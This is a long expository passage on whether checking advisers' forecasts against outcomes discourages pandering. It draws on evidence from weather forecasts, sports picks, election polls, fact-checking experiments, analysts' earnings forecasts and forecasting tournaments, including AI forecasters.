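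If every incumbent followed his own evidence, choosing the popular policy would be enough to beat a slightly weaker challenger, so incumbents would be tempted to pander instead. Snyder (2011), writing for Stanford's business school, cites California governor Earl Warren as an example of pandering. In 1950, facing a difficult re-election campaign, Warren proposed a loyalty oath for all state employees. Seven months earlier he had denounced a similar oath for university teachers, and his later writings show that he expected the new one to do little good.

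Snyder also describes a model by Ashworth and Shotts (2010) in which voters re-elect an incumbent who chose the popular policy unless someone proves him wrong, but re-elect one who chose the unpopular policy only if someone proves him right. News coverage that is informative but sometimes mistaken can then increase pandering, because a politician with good evidence for an unpopular policy fears that commentators will wrongly condemn it.

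Canes-Wrone and Shotts examined 235 presidential budget proposals from 1972 to 1999 and found, according to Newswise, that presidents whose approval ratings were well above or below average were the most inclined to take unpopular positions. This fits the idea that presidents defy opinion when they are secure enough to risk it or desperate enough to need to, but it does not show whether their choices depended on voters' chance of seeing the results.

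### The option not taken

An honest audience that records every outcome it sees will still miss the outcomes of the choices it did not make. Computer scientists call this the selective labels problem. Suppose an adviser tells a bank to reject 40 of 100 loan applicants, and 54 of the 60 it accepts repay. She was right on 90 percent of the loans the bank made. Her accuracy over all 100 applicants could be anything from 54 percent, if everyone she rejected would have repaid, to 94 percent, if none of them would have, and the bank's records would be the same in either case.

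A scoring rule that works for ordinary forecasts can fail when advice affects which forecasts can be checked. *General Truthfulness Characterizations Via Convex Analysis* (2012) explains this using a model by Chen and Kash. In the model, an expert states the probability of each outcome under each possible action, the decision maker chooses an action, and only the forecast for that action can be checked against an outcome.

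Suppose a doctor believes that a new treatment works for 60 percent of patients and an old one for 10 percent. The hospital will use whichever treatment she rates higher and score her forecast for that treatment by its Brier loss. If she is honest, the hospital will use the new treatment and her expected loss will be 0.24. If she says the new treatment works for only 5 percent, the hospital will use the old one and never test her false claim. Her expected loss will then be only 0.09, because the old treatment's result is easier to predict.

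The hospital can remove this incentive by choosing at random some of the time. Suppose it gives the higher-rated treatment with probability 0.9 and the other with probability 0.1, and divides the doctor's loss by the probability of the treatment it used. Her expected charge is then

0.9 × (loss on the higher-rated treatment / 0.9) + 0.1 × (loss on the other / 0.1)

The probabilities cancel, so her expected loss is the sum of the two losses whichever treatment she makes look better. She therefore does best by stating her true belief about each. Her expected loss is 0.33 if she is honest and 0.63 if she lies about the new treatment.

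One patient in ten, however, gets a treatment that the hospital believes is worse, which lowers the success rate from 60 percent to 55. Cutting the share to one in a hundred would reduce the drop to half a point, but the doctor's loss on the rare cases would then be multiplied by 100 instead of 10, and her pay would depend heavily on a few patients. If the hospital only wants to know which treatment is better, it could instead pay her for each patient who recovers. She would then recommend the new treatment, and no random choice would be needed, but she would have no reason to state the probabilities accurately.

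Advisers can also mislead by leaving things out. *Decision-Relevant Predictions* (2026) considers a manager deciding whether to keep old software or install an update that may exceed its target, meet it, or fail in a minor or major way. A forecast that groups minor and major failures together can be accurate and still lead her to the wrong choice. If she keeps the old software, she cannot tell that the forecast left out important information about the update.

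### Forecasts that change what they forecast

Some forecasts, which researchers call performative, change the outcome they predict. If a trusted analyst says that a bank will fail, depositors may withdraw their money and make it fail. If she says it is sound, they may leave their money in and it may survive. Either forecast would then prove correct, so checking would reward her equally for both.

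Election forecasts could work in the opposite direction if supporters of a clear favourite stay at home. Suppose a candidate has a 90 percent chance of winning when the published forecast is 50 percent, and her chance drops by two points for every ten points the forecast rises. A forecaster who publishes 90 percent will lower the candidate's chance to 82 percent and prove overconfident. Only a forecast of about 83 percent would still be accurate after publication.

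A forecaster who wants to minimise her expected Brier loss would do slightly better to publish 79 percent than that figure. Publishing 79 percent encourages enough supporters to vote to raise the candidate's chance to 84 percent. The forecast is then five points too low, but the result is easier to predict, and the Brier score rewards predictability as well as accuracy. A scoring rule guarantees honesty only when the forecast does not affect the probabilities.

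One response is to ask for a separate forecast for each action the audience might take, such as the bank's chance of failing if depositors stay and its chance if they leave. *Conditional Forecasts and Proper Scoring Rules for Reliable and Accurate Performative Predictions* (2025) distinguishes forecasts that correctly predict what people observe from forecasts that correctly predict what would have happened under other actions. The two can differ even when the records are perfect. If doctors give a strong drug mainly to their sickest patients, a forecast that people who take it will do badly may match every record and still be wrong about what the drug would do for a patient chosen at random. Giving the drug at random would remove this difference, but with the same drawback as in the hospital example.

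A forecaster can also seal her prediction until the result is known. Nobody can then react to it, so the score measures only her accuracy. But anyone who has to act before then must do so without her advice.

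## Evidence from weather, sports and election reporting

People who hear a weather forecast can compare it with the weather within a day, so forecasters are checked more regularly than almost any other public advisers. The forecast does not affect the weather, and few people have political reasons to prefer one forecast to another. Checking advice against outcomes should therefore work at least as well here as in any other field.

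The record of American government forecasters is encouraging. The US National Weather Service began giving the public probabilities of rain nationwide in 1965, according to *Probability Forecasting in Meteorology* (1984), by Allan Murphy and Robert Winkler. Murphy and Winkler had already found, in *Reliability of Subjective Probability Forecasts of Precipitation and Temperature* (1977), that forecasters could state such probabilities reliably. When forecasters gave a 20 percent chance of rain, it rained roughly 20 percent of the time, according to Gentzkow and Shapiro's summary of the results. Forecasters also gave ranges for the day's temperature, with the probability that each range would be right, and the actual temperature fell inside the ranges almost exactly as often as predicted.

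This match between stated probabilities and frequencies is called calibration, and a forecast can be calibrated but useless. If it rains on 21 percent of days, a forecaster who says 21 percent every day is perfectly calibrated but doesn't help anyone tell which days will be wet. Meteorologists therefore also compute a skill score, the percentage by which a forecaster's average Brier loss falls below the loss from always stating the local average. Murphy and Winkler's 1977 sample of Weather Service forecasts had a skill score of about 31 percent.

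These studies had no comparison group of forecasters whom nobody checked. Government forecasters also don't depend on audience ratings, so they may have had little reason to slant their forecasts even without being checked. Commercial forecasters are a harder test of whether checking prevents pandering, because they do depend on ratings.

### When viewers mind one error more than the other

For *Verification of The Weather Channel Probability of Precipitation Forecasts*, Bickel and Kim (2008) recorded the forecasts on the Weather Channel's website every day for 14 months from November 2004. They compared about 169,000 probabilities for 42 American locations with hourly rain records. Near-term forecasts between 40 and 90 percent were well calibrated, but low ones were not. The channel gave a 20 percent chance of rain for the same day 4,930 times. It rained on only about 270 of those occasions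 (5.5 percent), instead of the 986 the forecasts implied.

*The weatherman is not a moron* (Curry, 2012) excerpts an article in which the journalist Nate Silver gave a widely repeated explanation. People do not mind when a forecaster predicts rain and the day turns out fine, but they curse him if unexpected rain ruins their picnic. Bruce Rose, a former vice president of the Weather Channel, told Silver that if its rain forecasts had no bias, "we'd probably be in trouble".

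If that is right, the check is working as an incentive, but the audience is not judging the forecaster on accuracy alone. Suppose a forecaster suffers the ordinary squared error on dry days and k times the squared error on wet ones. If she believes the chance of rain is p, her best forecast y satisfies

y / (1 − y) = k × p / (1 − p)

With a k of about 4.3, a forecaster who believes the chance of rain is 5.5 percent forecasts 20 percent. She overstates the chance because she knows that every forecast will be checked against the outcome.

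However, the same k would turn a belief of 50 percent into a forecast of 81 percent, and the channel's middle forecasts were not inflated this way. Viewers' anger fits the record only if they get angry mainly when a forecast led them to expect a dry day. Seasonal differences offer some support for this. From April to September, when people plan more picnics, the average same-day forecast was 8.6 points too high, compared with 2.9 points in the rest of the year.

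Bickel and Kim, who worked closely with Rose, suggest a more ordinary cause. The channel's meteorologists edited verbal forecasts rather than probabilities, for example changing "partly cloudy" to "isolated thunder". Software then made the smallest adjustment to the underlying probabilities that would fit the new words. The software counted anything up to 29 percent as dry, so it seems to have treated all low probabilities as nearly the same. Forecasters might make more of these edits in summer, when storms are scattered. The eight-day forecasts also overstated the chance of rain, by about five percentage points. People rarely edited those forecasts, so a forecaster's fear of complaints cannot easily explain the error.

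The evidence of deliberate distortion is stronger for 50 percent forecasts. *Comparing NWS PoP Forecasts to Third-Party Providers* (Bickel, Floehr and Kim, 2011) reports that the channel intentionally avoided that figure because it thought users would take it for ignorance. According to another excerpt from Silver's article, which Sharp posted, the channel moved such forecasts up to 60 percent or down to 40. In the 2004–06 data, it gave a 60 percent chance of rain eight days ahead 4,082 times and a 50 percent chance only 95 times. Where it rains about one day in five, a 50 percent forecast is informative because it means rain is much more likely than usual. The channel was changing its forecasts to look well informed, which is pandering in the ordinary sense, even though the forecasts could be checked against the weather every day.

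Some commercial forecasters have understated the chance of rain rather than overstated it. Brooks, Witt and Eilts (1997), in *Verification of Public Weather Forecasts Available Via the Media*, tracked forecasts in Oklahoma City for 14 months from January 1994. The two media outlets that gave numerical probabilities both understated the chance of rain, and it rained on about 12 percent of the occasions when they put the chance at zero. In one outlet's seven-day-ahead forecasts, it rained more often after a forecast of zero than after a forecast of 20 percent. If fear of complaints about unexpected rain shaped forecasts everywhere, this is the error stations should be least likely to make.

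There is some direct evidence that audiences forgive false alarms. *That's not what my app says* reports a survey in which a large majority did not consider a rain forecast inaccurate when their own location stayed dry, as long as it rained nearby. The excerpted survey does not establish how the same people would react to unexpected rain.

When a forecast is a single picture, leaning towards rain can help people, since getting soaked is worse than carrying an umbrella for nothing. But a wrong forecast affects people differently. In *What a rain cloud really means on weather apps*, an article for the British consumer organisation Which?, Rhodes reports complaints from attractions, including Chester Zoo, that one rain cloud for a mostly dry day keeps visitors away. An unbiased probability of rain lets the zoo's visitors and a farmer with hay to bring in each decide for themselves.

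### Seeing the weather without seeing the record

Viewers see whether it rained, but they rarely see how often it rains after a forecast of 20 percent. A single day, wet or dry, cannot refute that forecast. Over 60 such days, an honest forecaster should see rain on about 12, while the Weather Channel's old forecasts would have been followed by rain on about three. Anyone who kept count would notice the difference within a season or two.

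Few people keep track of how often forecasts are right. The World's *Bad weather* (2013) describes how Stefanie Eggleston, a fifth-grade pupil in Missouri, did so with her father for seven months. They had to record the ten o'clock news on every local network, and they found the forecasts less accurate than people might think. Brooks and colleagues wrote that information on the quality of public forecasts was difficult, if not impossible, to obtain. They had to leave some stations out of their rain comparison because those stations gave only a picture of a cloud or phrases such as "kind of crummy".

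A manager who ranked forecasters by their average scores could also easily miss a fault that would be clear from a simple count. Saying 20 percent when the chance is 5.5 percent adds only 0.021 to a forecaster's expected Brier loss. Such forecasts made up 28 percent of the Weather Channel's same-day total, so correcting all of them would have lowered its average loss from 0.095 to about 0.089 and raised its skill score from 36 percent to about 40 percent.

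The larger study by Bickel, Floehr and Kim covers almost 13 million forecasts at 734 American weather stations from November 2008 to October 2010. In that period, the Weather Channel's next-day summer forecasts overstated the chance of precipitation by less than one percentage point on average, down from more than six in the earlier sample. Its next-day winter forecasts overstated it by about three points, up from one and a half. The two studies used different places, so neither change can be attributed to the publication of the first study.

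The National Weather Service, by contrast, gave chances of rain that were too low in its three-day summer forecasts, which averaged 15.8 percent when rain fell 21.9 percent of the time. Part of that gap arises because its website usually showed no figure for chances below 20 percent, and the researchers counted a blank as zero. Most of its probabilities failed a strict calibration test, though with samples this large even small errors are enough to fail it.

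The government's Weather Service forecast better than the Weather Channel. One day ahead, its skill scores were 47 percent in winter and 36 percent in summer, against the channel's 42 and 33. The channel was at a disadvantage in western states, where it had to forecast slightly further ahead, but the Weather Service also led in the Northeast, where the tasks were the same. The channel still ran the most popular weather website in the country, possibly because of its presentation and more convenient forecast hours. It kept its audience despite a measurably worse record, and advisers have less reason to fear having their advice checked against outcomes if a poor record doesn't drive their audience away.

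Stations also publish forecasts with almost no value. The Weather Channel's eight-day forecasts in 2004–06 had a skill score of minus 12 percent, so a viewer would have done better with the local average. Paul Deanno, a chief meteorologist in Miami, opposed forecasts beyond seven days. He told Next TV's *Is Your Weatherman Off the Mark?* that managers press forecasters to balance what is scientifically accurate against "what's promotable".

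Recent comparisons mostly rank providers by accuracy rather than test their calibration. ForecastWatch's *Analysis of 2024 One-to-Five Day Out Forecasts* (2025) compared 15 providers worldwide and put Microsoft first with 79.51 percent and the Weather Channel second with 79.23. (Foreca, one of the companies ranked, is a ForecastWatch client.) Rhodes reports that in a University of Reading study, British apps rated rain more likely than not 17 percent of the time, while it rained only 12 percent of the time. Perfectly calibrated apps could produce the same figures, so they do not establish that the old bias persists. If the apps gave a 65 percent chance of rain on those 17 occasions in 100 and a 1 percent chance on the other 83, it would rain about 12 times.

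The choice of test days also matters, because a developer can check every forecast against a true outcome and still reward the wrong model. *How Wet-Biased Datasets Shape the Training and Mislead the Evaluation* (2026) examines AI models for short-range rain forecasting that developers train and test on data with too much rain. Suppose a model always forecasts a 20 percent chance of rain in a place where it rains 20 percent of the time. On a test set where it rains in 40 percent of cases, its forecasts look far too low, and a developer who tunes it to that test will make it overstate the chance of rain in actual use. Weighting each case by its real-world frequency corrects the test.

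### The forecast and the explanation

A local newscast may tell viewers how hot tomorrow will be and why today was so hot. Viewers can check the forecast against a thermometer within a day, but they can't judge from anything they see tomorrow whether the station was right to bring up climate change when explaining today's heat.

In *Man Bites Dog*, Mastrorocco, Ornaghi and colleagues studied transcripts from 178 American local television stations in 66 media markets between 2010 and 2018. They compared each day's temperature with the average for that date in 2000–2009, then counted the segments about local weather and the mentions of climate change. They called a market Republican-leaning if it was in the top quarter for the Republican vote in 2008, and Democratic-leaning if it was in the bottom quarter.

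On the hottest 5 percent of summer days, relative to the local average, stations in Democratic-leaning markets mentioned climate change more than usual. Stations in Republican-leaning markets mentioned it less than usual, though the evidence for that decline is weaker. On most other days, mentions hardly changed. Stations in Democratic-leaning markets also increased their weather coverage more steeply as the weather became more extreme, while those in Republican-leaning markets gave more time to small deviations.

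Mastrorocco and colleagues attribute the pattern to viewers who dislike news that contradicts their beliefs, but a concern for looking accurate could also produce it, as in other divided markets. The study also does not isolate the effect of checking, because it did not measure whether the stations' temperature forecasts leaned towards their audiences' politics, and because claims about climate change are both partisan and impossible to check against the next day's weather.

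Differences in coverage may also reflect what each audience finds surprising. In *What is Newsworthy?*, Armona, Gentzkow and colleagues (2024) studied American network news from 1968 to 2013 and measured how far events departed from what viewers had reason to expect. The networks seemed to favour bad unemployment news over good, and casualties in Iraq over those in Afghanistan, but much of this apparent bias disappeared once the researchers accounted for how surprising each event was. Surprise is a less natural explanation for the climate result, because viewers who doubt climate change should find evidence of it more surprising, yet their stations mentioned it less.

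### Football picks

Weather forecasts may be honest because people act on them. A farmer who loses a crop to a bad forecast has more reason to care about accuracy than a voter with a mistaken view of tax policy. Gentzkow and Shapiro therefore also tested newspaper predictions of American football games, where readers have much less at stake.

Their main data are the picks of *New York Times* sports editors from 1994 to 2000. If newspapers say what their readers would like to hear, the editors should have favoured the city's two teams, the Giants and the Jets. An editor may also pick the Giants because they are the better team, so the test needs a neutral standard. Gentzkow and Shapiro used the opening betting line, which reflects what the betting market expects, and estimated

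pick = α + δ (team at home − team away) + γ (betting line)

The pick is 1 if the editor chose the home team and 0 otherwise. The term in brackets is 1 if the team in question is at home, −1 if it is away and 0 if it is not playing. The betting line is split into ten bands, from the heaviest underdogs to the strongest favourites. The coefficient δ measures how much more often the editors picked a team than the line would justify.

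The editors picked the Giants somewhat more often than average and the Jets somewhat less often, showing no overall favour to New York teams. Six *Boston Globe* experts showed a similar pattern in their picks from 1983 to 1994. They favoured the local team, the Patriots, more than the average team, but the Patriots were not their favourite, and they favoured several other teams about as much.

The model predicts no bias when a check is quick and certain, but finding none is weak evidence that the check is the reason. The evidence from both newspapers lacks a comparison with sports judgements that nobody could check. A pick also records only a winner, so a slight preference for the Giants would change an editor's picks only in close games. Readers who want flattery may look for it in the match reports, where an editor can praise a losing team without making a prediction.

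Love, Kopeć and Guest found more favouritism in a later study, *Optimism Bias in Fans and Sports Reporters* (2015). They asked football fans how many games various teams would win in the coming season. Each team plays 16 games and every win for one team is a loss for another, so the forecasts for all the teams should average eight wins. Fans expected too many wins for the teams they liked, and so did reporters assigned by the broadcaster ESPN to cover a particular team. These reporters knew the season's results would prove them right or wrong, although only months later.

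They may have believed what they wrote. Simmons and Massey (2012), in *Is Optimism Real?*, promised fans either $5 or $50 for correctly predicting the winner of one game. Fans whose favourite team was playing were much more likely than neutral fans to pick that team, even when promised $50. A reward for accuracy can discourage people from saying what they do not believe, but it does much less to correct sincere mistakes. The absence of bias at the *Times* may therefore be due as much to the editors' detachment as to the speed of the results.

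### Airtime for Bush and Gore

No outcome shows whether a newspaper's political endorsement was right, as a final score does for its football picks. In the 2000 presidential election, George W. Bush received almost 90 percent of newspaper endorsements in the poorest quarter of states and fewer than 55 percent in the richest quarter. His share of the vote was almost 60 percent in the poorest quarter and just over 40 percent in the richest. Gentzkow and Shapiro, who report these figures, call them only suggestive. Editors may share their neighbours' politics without slanting their endorsements to please readers.

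Their own election test concerns local television in the last 30 days of that campaign. They had data on how many seconds Bush and Al Gore spoke on evening news programmes at 74 stations in 58 of the country's 60 largest media markets. For each station they calculated

imbalance = (Bush's share of the two candidates' speaking time − ½)²

which is zero if the candidates had equal time and 0.25 if only one of them spoke. They then compared the average in each market with the number of local stations broadcasting news.

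One additional station was associated with about 0.006 less imbalance, which is a third of a standard deviation, or roughly the difference between a 60–40 split and a 56–44 split. The result held after controlling for region, population, income and total speaking time.

This is a test of competition and involves no verified predictions. In the model, competition matters because a rival may expose a false report, but giving Gore 40 percent of the airtime is not a false report. Equal time may not even be accurate if one candidate did more that was worth reporting. Stations were also not assigned to cities at random. Places with many stations may have more mixed audiences, which in the same model would reduce slant without any exposure by rivals. The finding is consistent with the theory but provides little evidence about what happens when audiences learn the truth.

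### Polls before election night

Election polls are a form of political reporting that can be checked against an outcome. Everyone knows the election result within days of a pollster's last survey, and journalists publish rankings of who came closest. Yet pollsters seem to herd, adjusting or withholding results that differ too much from everyone else's.

Public Policy Polling, an American firm, surveyed a Colorado state senate district in September 2013, before a recall vote on its senator, Angela Giron. The poll showed her losing by 12 points. Barack Obama had won the district by almost 20, so the firm's director, Tom Jensen, decided the figures could not be right and did not publish them. Giron lost by 12 points. Jensen may have sincerely disbelieved the poll, but his decision still kept the evidence from the public.

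Statisticians can look for herding because random sampling guarantees some disagreement among polls. If a race is exactly tied, a poll of 800 people will show a margin of 2.5 points or less only about half the time. Too much agreement therefore suggests that someone has interfered. Silver made this argument about polls in the final weeks of American campaigns in *Here's Proof Some Pollsters Are Putting A Thumb On The Scale* (2014). Shortly before the 2024 presidential election, he examined 249 polls from the seven closest states and found that 193 showed a margin of 2.5 points or less. He calculated that only about 55 percent, or 137, should have been that close even if every state had been tied.

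Chance cannot plausibly explain a gap that large, but pollsters' concern for their reputations is not the only other explanation. Many pollsters in 2024 weighted their samples by how respondents said they had voted in 2020. This pulls results towards the 2020 result and towards one another, even if no pollster looks at a rival's figures. The count shows that the polls were not independent random samples, but it doesn't show how much of the agreement came from fear of standing out.

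Comparing polls with election results does little to discourage herding, because the average of other polls is usually a better prediction than any single poll. Suppose a poll's margin has a typical sampling error of 3.5 points. The average of ten independent polls has an error of about 1.1, so a pollster who copies that average will usually come closer to the result than one who publishes her own figure. Ranking pollsters by final error therefore rewards copying. If all pollsters copy, they repeat the same early figures and the average stops improving. Each firm looks more accurate, but the public gets fewer independent measurements.

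A pollster who refuses to herd also risks being visibly wrong. Ann Selzer's final Iowa poll in 2014 put the Republican candidate for the Senate seven points ahead when most others showed a close race, and the Republican won by more than eight. Her final Iowa poll in 2024 put Kamala Harris three points ahead, and Donald Trump won the state by 13. Sampling error alone can't explain a 16-point miss, so something else was wrong with the 2024 poll. But Selzer published what her evidence showed both times, and a ranking based on a single election would have made her look brilliant in 2014 and incompetent in 2024.

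Weather forecasters can check their forecasts against outcomes hundreds of times a year, so bad luck soon averages out and a persistent bias shows. A pollster may be tested in a major race only once every two years, under different conditions each time, with partisans ready to treat an unwelcome figure as proof of bad faith. Comparing accurate weather forecasts with slanted political news therefore cannot isolate the effect of checking, because repetition, stakes and partisanship also differ.

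### Warning politicians about fact-checkers

To isolate the effect of a check, researchers have to assign it at random. Nyhan and Reifler (2015) did so in *The Effect of Fact-Checking on Elites*, a field experiment with 1,169 state legislators in nine American states where the fact-checking organisation PolitiFact was active. In the months before the November 2012 election, they sent a randomly chosen group a series of letters about the damage a bad rating could do to a politician's reputation and chances of re-election. A second group received letters saying that researchers were studying the accuracy of politicians' statements, with no mention of fact-checkers. A third group received no letters.

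About 1 percent of the legislators who received the warning later got a negative PolitiFact rating or had their accuracy publicly questioned, compared with just under 3 percent of the others. Because the researchers assigned the letters at random, the warning is a credible cause of the difference. The reduction is more than half, but it is based on only a couple of dozen cases, since fact-checkers and journalists paid little attention to most state legislators, whether or not they were warned.

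The letters reminded legislators of a check that already existed, without changing how likely PolitiFact was to check them, so the experiment measures the effect of making the threat more vivid. It also counts only the doubtful statements that someone caught, not all those that legislators made. A politician can avoid a bad rating by telling the truth, but also by saying less or sticking to remarks that nobody can test.

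In *Fact-Checking Politicians* (2022), Mattozzi, Nocito and Sobbrio worked with an Italian fact-checking company to randomise which politicians had their false statements corrected. Politicians who were fact-checked made fewer false statements for several weeks afterwards. The results also suggest that they became more ambiguous and made fewer verifiable claims, so voters would hear fewer falsehoods without necessarily being better informed.

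## Outcomes that arrive late or never

Much advice can't be checked as quickly as a weather forecast, and some can't be checked at all. An economist who says that a tax reform will raise investment over ten years may retire before the figures come in. An epidemiologist may be right that a pandemic is dangerously likely even if none occurs. A correspondent covering a foreign war describes events that have already happened, but readers may never agree on what happened. And if a doctor tells a minister that it is morally wrong to close schools to protect the old, no later event can prove her right or wrong.

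In Gentzkow and Shapiro's model, all these advisers would simply have a low probability of verification, but in practice their situations differ. A late outcome can still deter an adviser from pandering if she thinks far enough ahead, and rare outcomes can deter her if she gives enough advice. Waiting longer does little to resolve disagreement about a war, however, and it doesn't help at all with a moral question.

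### How long a check can wait

An adviser who has an 80 percent chance each year of keeping her post for the next can expect to serve five years, counting the current one. If the truth is certain to come out after T years, a share 0.8^T of that expected time falls after the check. Until then she benefits from any standing she gained by shading her advice towards her audience's beliefs, and afterwards her standing suffers for it. In the threshold model, 0.8^T therefore replaces the verification probability.

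In the bribery example, editors with no opinion of their own needed a later check to carry a weight of at least 0.25 for them to report honestly. A check that is certain to happen has a weight of 0.26 after six years and 0.21 after seven, so one that comes later than about six years would not keep them honest. For a tax reform that takes ten years to show its effects, the weight is only 0.11. Editors who shared their readers' 65 percent confidence in the governor needed a weight of 0.64, so the truth would have to come out within about two years. These figures illustrate the mechanism and are not estimates for any real adviser.

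If there is only an even chance that the truth will ever come out, the limit of six years shrinks to about three. An institution can wait longer than a person. A newspaper with a 95 percent chance of surviving each year could stay honest because of a check 27 years away, provided its editors care about its reputation after they leave and its readers remember what it printed.

### Forecasts of company earnings

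Financial analysts forecast a company's earnings many months before the company announces them and again shortly before, so researchers can compare how the same people forecast the same figure as the outcome gets closer. Gentzkow and Shapiro cite two studies, by Kang, O'Brien and Sivaramakrishnan (1994) and by Raedy, Shane and Yang, as evidence that bias shrinks as the announcement approaches. They suggest that investors are more likely to notice a slanted forecast, and to hold it against the analyst, when the result follows soon after.

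In *Horizon-Dependent Underreaction in Financial Analysts' Earnings Forecasts*, Raedy, Shane and Yang (2006) found that analysts changed their forecasts too little in response to news, and that the shortfall was greater for more distant earnings. An analyst who shades her forecasts towards what investors already believe would produce this pattern, but so would one who is slow to absorb news.

Volatile earnings also make a check less informative, because an analyst can blame a bad forecast on bad luck. Lim (2001), in *Rationality and Analysts' Forecast Bias*, found that forecasts were more optimistic for smaller companies and for those with more volatile earnings, as Gentzkow and Shapiro's model would predict. Lim, however, attributes this to analysts currying favour with managers to get better information.

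An analyst who does this may be biased even if she cares only about accuracy. Suppose a neutral analyst's forecasts have a typical error of 10 cents a share, so her average squared error is 100. If overstating earnings by 3 cents persuades managers to talk to her, and what they tell her reduces her random error to 8 cents, her average squared error falls to 9 + 64, or 73. Access to managers probably helps most when public figures are a poor guide, which would explain why the bias is greater for volatile companies.

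Hong and Kubik explain that brokers want optimistic forecasts because these attract buyers, who pay commission, while few investors are willing or able to bet on a fall. They also mention a survey of about 30 investment professionals, who blamed optimism on conflicts of interest more than on errors of judgement.

The direction of the bias supports these explanations. An analyst who pandered to investors' beliefs would be too pessimistic about companies that investors disliked, whereas managers and brokers nearly always prefer good news. The effect of the horizon is harder to attribute, because managers may want high forecasts early in the year and forecasts they can beat just before the announcement. The earnings studies are therefore consistent with the claim that delay weakens a check, but they do not isolate the effect of delay.

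### How many outcomes it takes

An employer learns little about an adviser from outcomes that arrive promptly but rarely. Suppose he wants to know whether an adviser's yes-or-no forecasts are right 70 percent of the time or only 60. He uses a test that passes a 60 percent forecaster one time in 20 and a 70 percent forecaster four times in five. He needs about 142 resolved forecasts. An adviser who forecasts daily would supply them in under five months, but one who forecasts only the winner of an election held every four years would take more than 500 years.

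Advice about unlikely events is even harder to check. Tetlock, Lu and Mellers (2022), in *False Dichotomy Alert*, ask what a prudent American president would have done in the autumn of 2019 if intelligence briefings had raised his estimate of a pandemic in 2020 from 1 percent to 10. The difference could justify extensive preparation, but one year's outcome hardly tests it. If an audience is undecided between an adviser who puts the yearly risk at 10 percent and another who puts it at 1 percent, a year without a pandemic lowers its confidence in the first from 50 percent to 48. Rejecting the 10 percent estimate at the usual 5 percent significance level would take 29 consecutive years without a pandemic, and rejecting the 1 percent estimate would take about 300.

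An adviser who correctly estimates the annual risk of a pandemic at 10 percent will therefore look slightly worse than her colleague in nine years out of ten. If she stays in post for five years, there is a 41 percent chance that a pandemic will prove her warning worthwhile in that time.

### Wars and other disputed facts

Gentzkow and Shapiro illustrate slant with three accounts of a battle that American troops fought in the Iraqi city of Samarra in December 2003. Fox News reported that the troops had killed at least 54 Iraqis. The *New York Times* reported that they had killed as many as 54 insurgents but added that Iraqis disputed the number. Al Jazeera reported that commanders had no proof and that the only bodies at the city's hospital were civilians'. A reader who later saw all three accounts would still not know which to believe, so a reporter who had slanted her story would run little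 risk of being caught.

Forecasters can avoid some disputes by agreeing in advance on what would count as an answer. Open Philanthropy, a grant-making organisation, found that old long-range forecasts were often too imprecise to score. A forecaster who expects to be judged has some reason to prefer vague wording, which she can later interpret to fit whatever happened. Even a precise forecast may be hard to check if the data are secret, or if the agency that collected them no longer does so reliably.

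### Political forecasts over 25 years

The psychologist Philip Tetlock collected experts' forecasts of political events one, three and five years ahead for *Expert Political Judgment* (2005). Specialists struggled to outperform experts from other fields. They also struggled to beat simple extrapolation from past frequencies when forecasting changes of leader, policy or economic conditions. Reviewers often exaggerated these findings. The study did not show that experts were no better than chimpanzees throwing darts. It also did not test forecasts beyond five years.

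A few questions from the same project came due much later. *Long-Range Subjective-Probability Forecasts of Slow-Motion Variables in World Politics* (Tetlock, Karvetski and colleagues, 2023) scores forecasts that small groups made in 1988 and 1997 about which countries would declare nuclear weapons and which borders would change within 5, 10 or 25 years. On the nuclear questions, specialists in nuclear proliferation had an average Brier loss of 0.034, compared with 0.057 for the other forecasters. On borders, specialists and non-specialists did about equally well, at 0.097 and 0.092. Losses grew with the horizon on both subjects, but two and a half times as fast on borders.

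The samples were small, with 13 forecasters in 1988 and 34 in 1997. Several outcomes could also have gone the other way. The specialists' lead would have been larger if Iran had acquired nuclear weapons before 2022, and would have disappeared if there had been a nuclear war. The forecasts are evidence that some people have a limited ability to predict the distant future. But the researchers promised the forecasters anonymity to spare them professional embarrassment, so the forecasts are not evidence that a check after 25 years keeps advisers honest.

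### What tournaments have added

Tetlock's later work relied on questions with quick answers. The American intelligence community sponsored a series of forecasting tournaments to improve its analysts' judgement. His team won by finding and training talented forecasters, the best of whom became known as superforecasters, and combining their forecasts. Over four years and more than 400 questions, the team's average Brier scores were 25 to 70 percent lower than those of the official control group, the competing teams and a prediction market of analysts with access to classified information. The organisers had chosen events that would resolve soon and seemed between 10 and 90 percent likely, and scoring works best on such events.

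A 2022 tournament tested whether this kind of skill carries over to the distant future. In it, 169 superforecasters and subject specialists forecast threats to humanity as far ahead as 2100. *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk* (Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025) reports that the specialists were more pessimistic than the superforecasters, and that four months of discussion, with rewards for sharing good arguments, changed neither group's forecasts much.

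Short-run results have not settled the argument either. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* scored the 38 questions, out of 172, that had resolved. Superforecasters and specialists were about equally accurate, and accuracy had almost no correlation with how likely people thought a catastrophe was. Both groups had overestimated progress in green hydrogen and in removing carbon dioxide from the air, but underestimated progress in AI. For example, superforecasters had put the chance of AI reaching gold-medal level at the International Mathematical Olympiad by July 2025, when it did, at 2.3 percent, and specialists had put it at 8.6 percent.

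AI systems have since caught up with the best human forecasters on ordinary questions. In July 2026 the Forecasting Research Institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* reported that several systems were statistically level with superforecasters, though the human forecasts dated from 2024. *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results* (Wilson 2026) describes the latest contest run by the forecasting platform Metaculus, in which ten professionals beat a team of the ten best bots by 0.26 points per question, a statistically insignificant margin.

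Even a tournament with known outcomes can reward copying. Half the questions on ForecastBench come from prediction markets, and forecasters see a recent market price before they answer. Dominus (2026), in *The Copier Line*, calculated that an entrant who repeated that price would have scored at least as well as 204 of the 273 entries on the leaderboard. The market price is a good forecast, so copying it makes sense for anyone who wants a high rank, just as copying the average poll does for a pollster. Dominus recommends publishing the copier's score beside the forecasters' scores so that readers can see what each forecaster added.

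Some questions never have an observable answer, such as what would have happened under a different policy. *The AI Forecasting Agenda* (Alexander, 2026) describes an attempt to test forecasts of this kind in *Freeciv*, a strategy game in which researchers can reload a saved position, change one decision and see what follows. The method produces true answers about cause and effect only within the game.

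### Judging by early signs

An audience that cannot wait for the outcome can judge an adviser by an earlier sign, such as investment in the first year after a tax reform. This works better the more closely the early sign tracks the eventual result. Suppose reforms are equally likely to succeed or fail in the long run, an adviser predicts the result correctly 70 percent of the time, and the first-year figure does so 60 percent of the time. If their errors are independent, her forecasts will agree with the first-year figure only 54 percent of the time. The forecasts of a colleague who is right 60 percent of the time will agree with it 52 percent of the time. Telling the two advisers apart would take about 3,850 forecasts, compared with 142 if the audience could check them against the eventual results.

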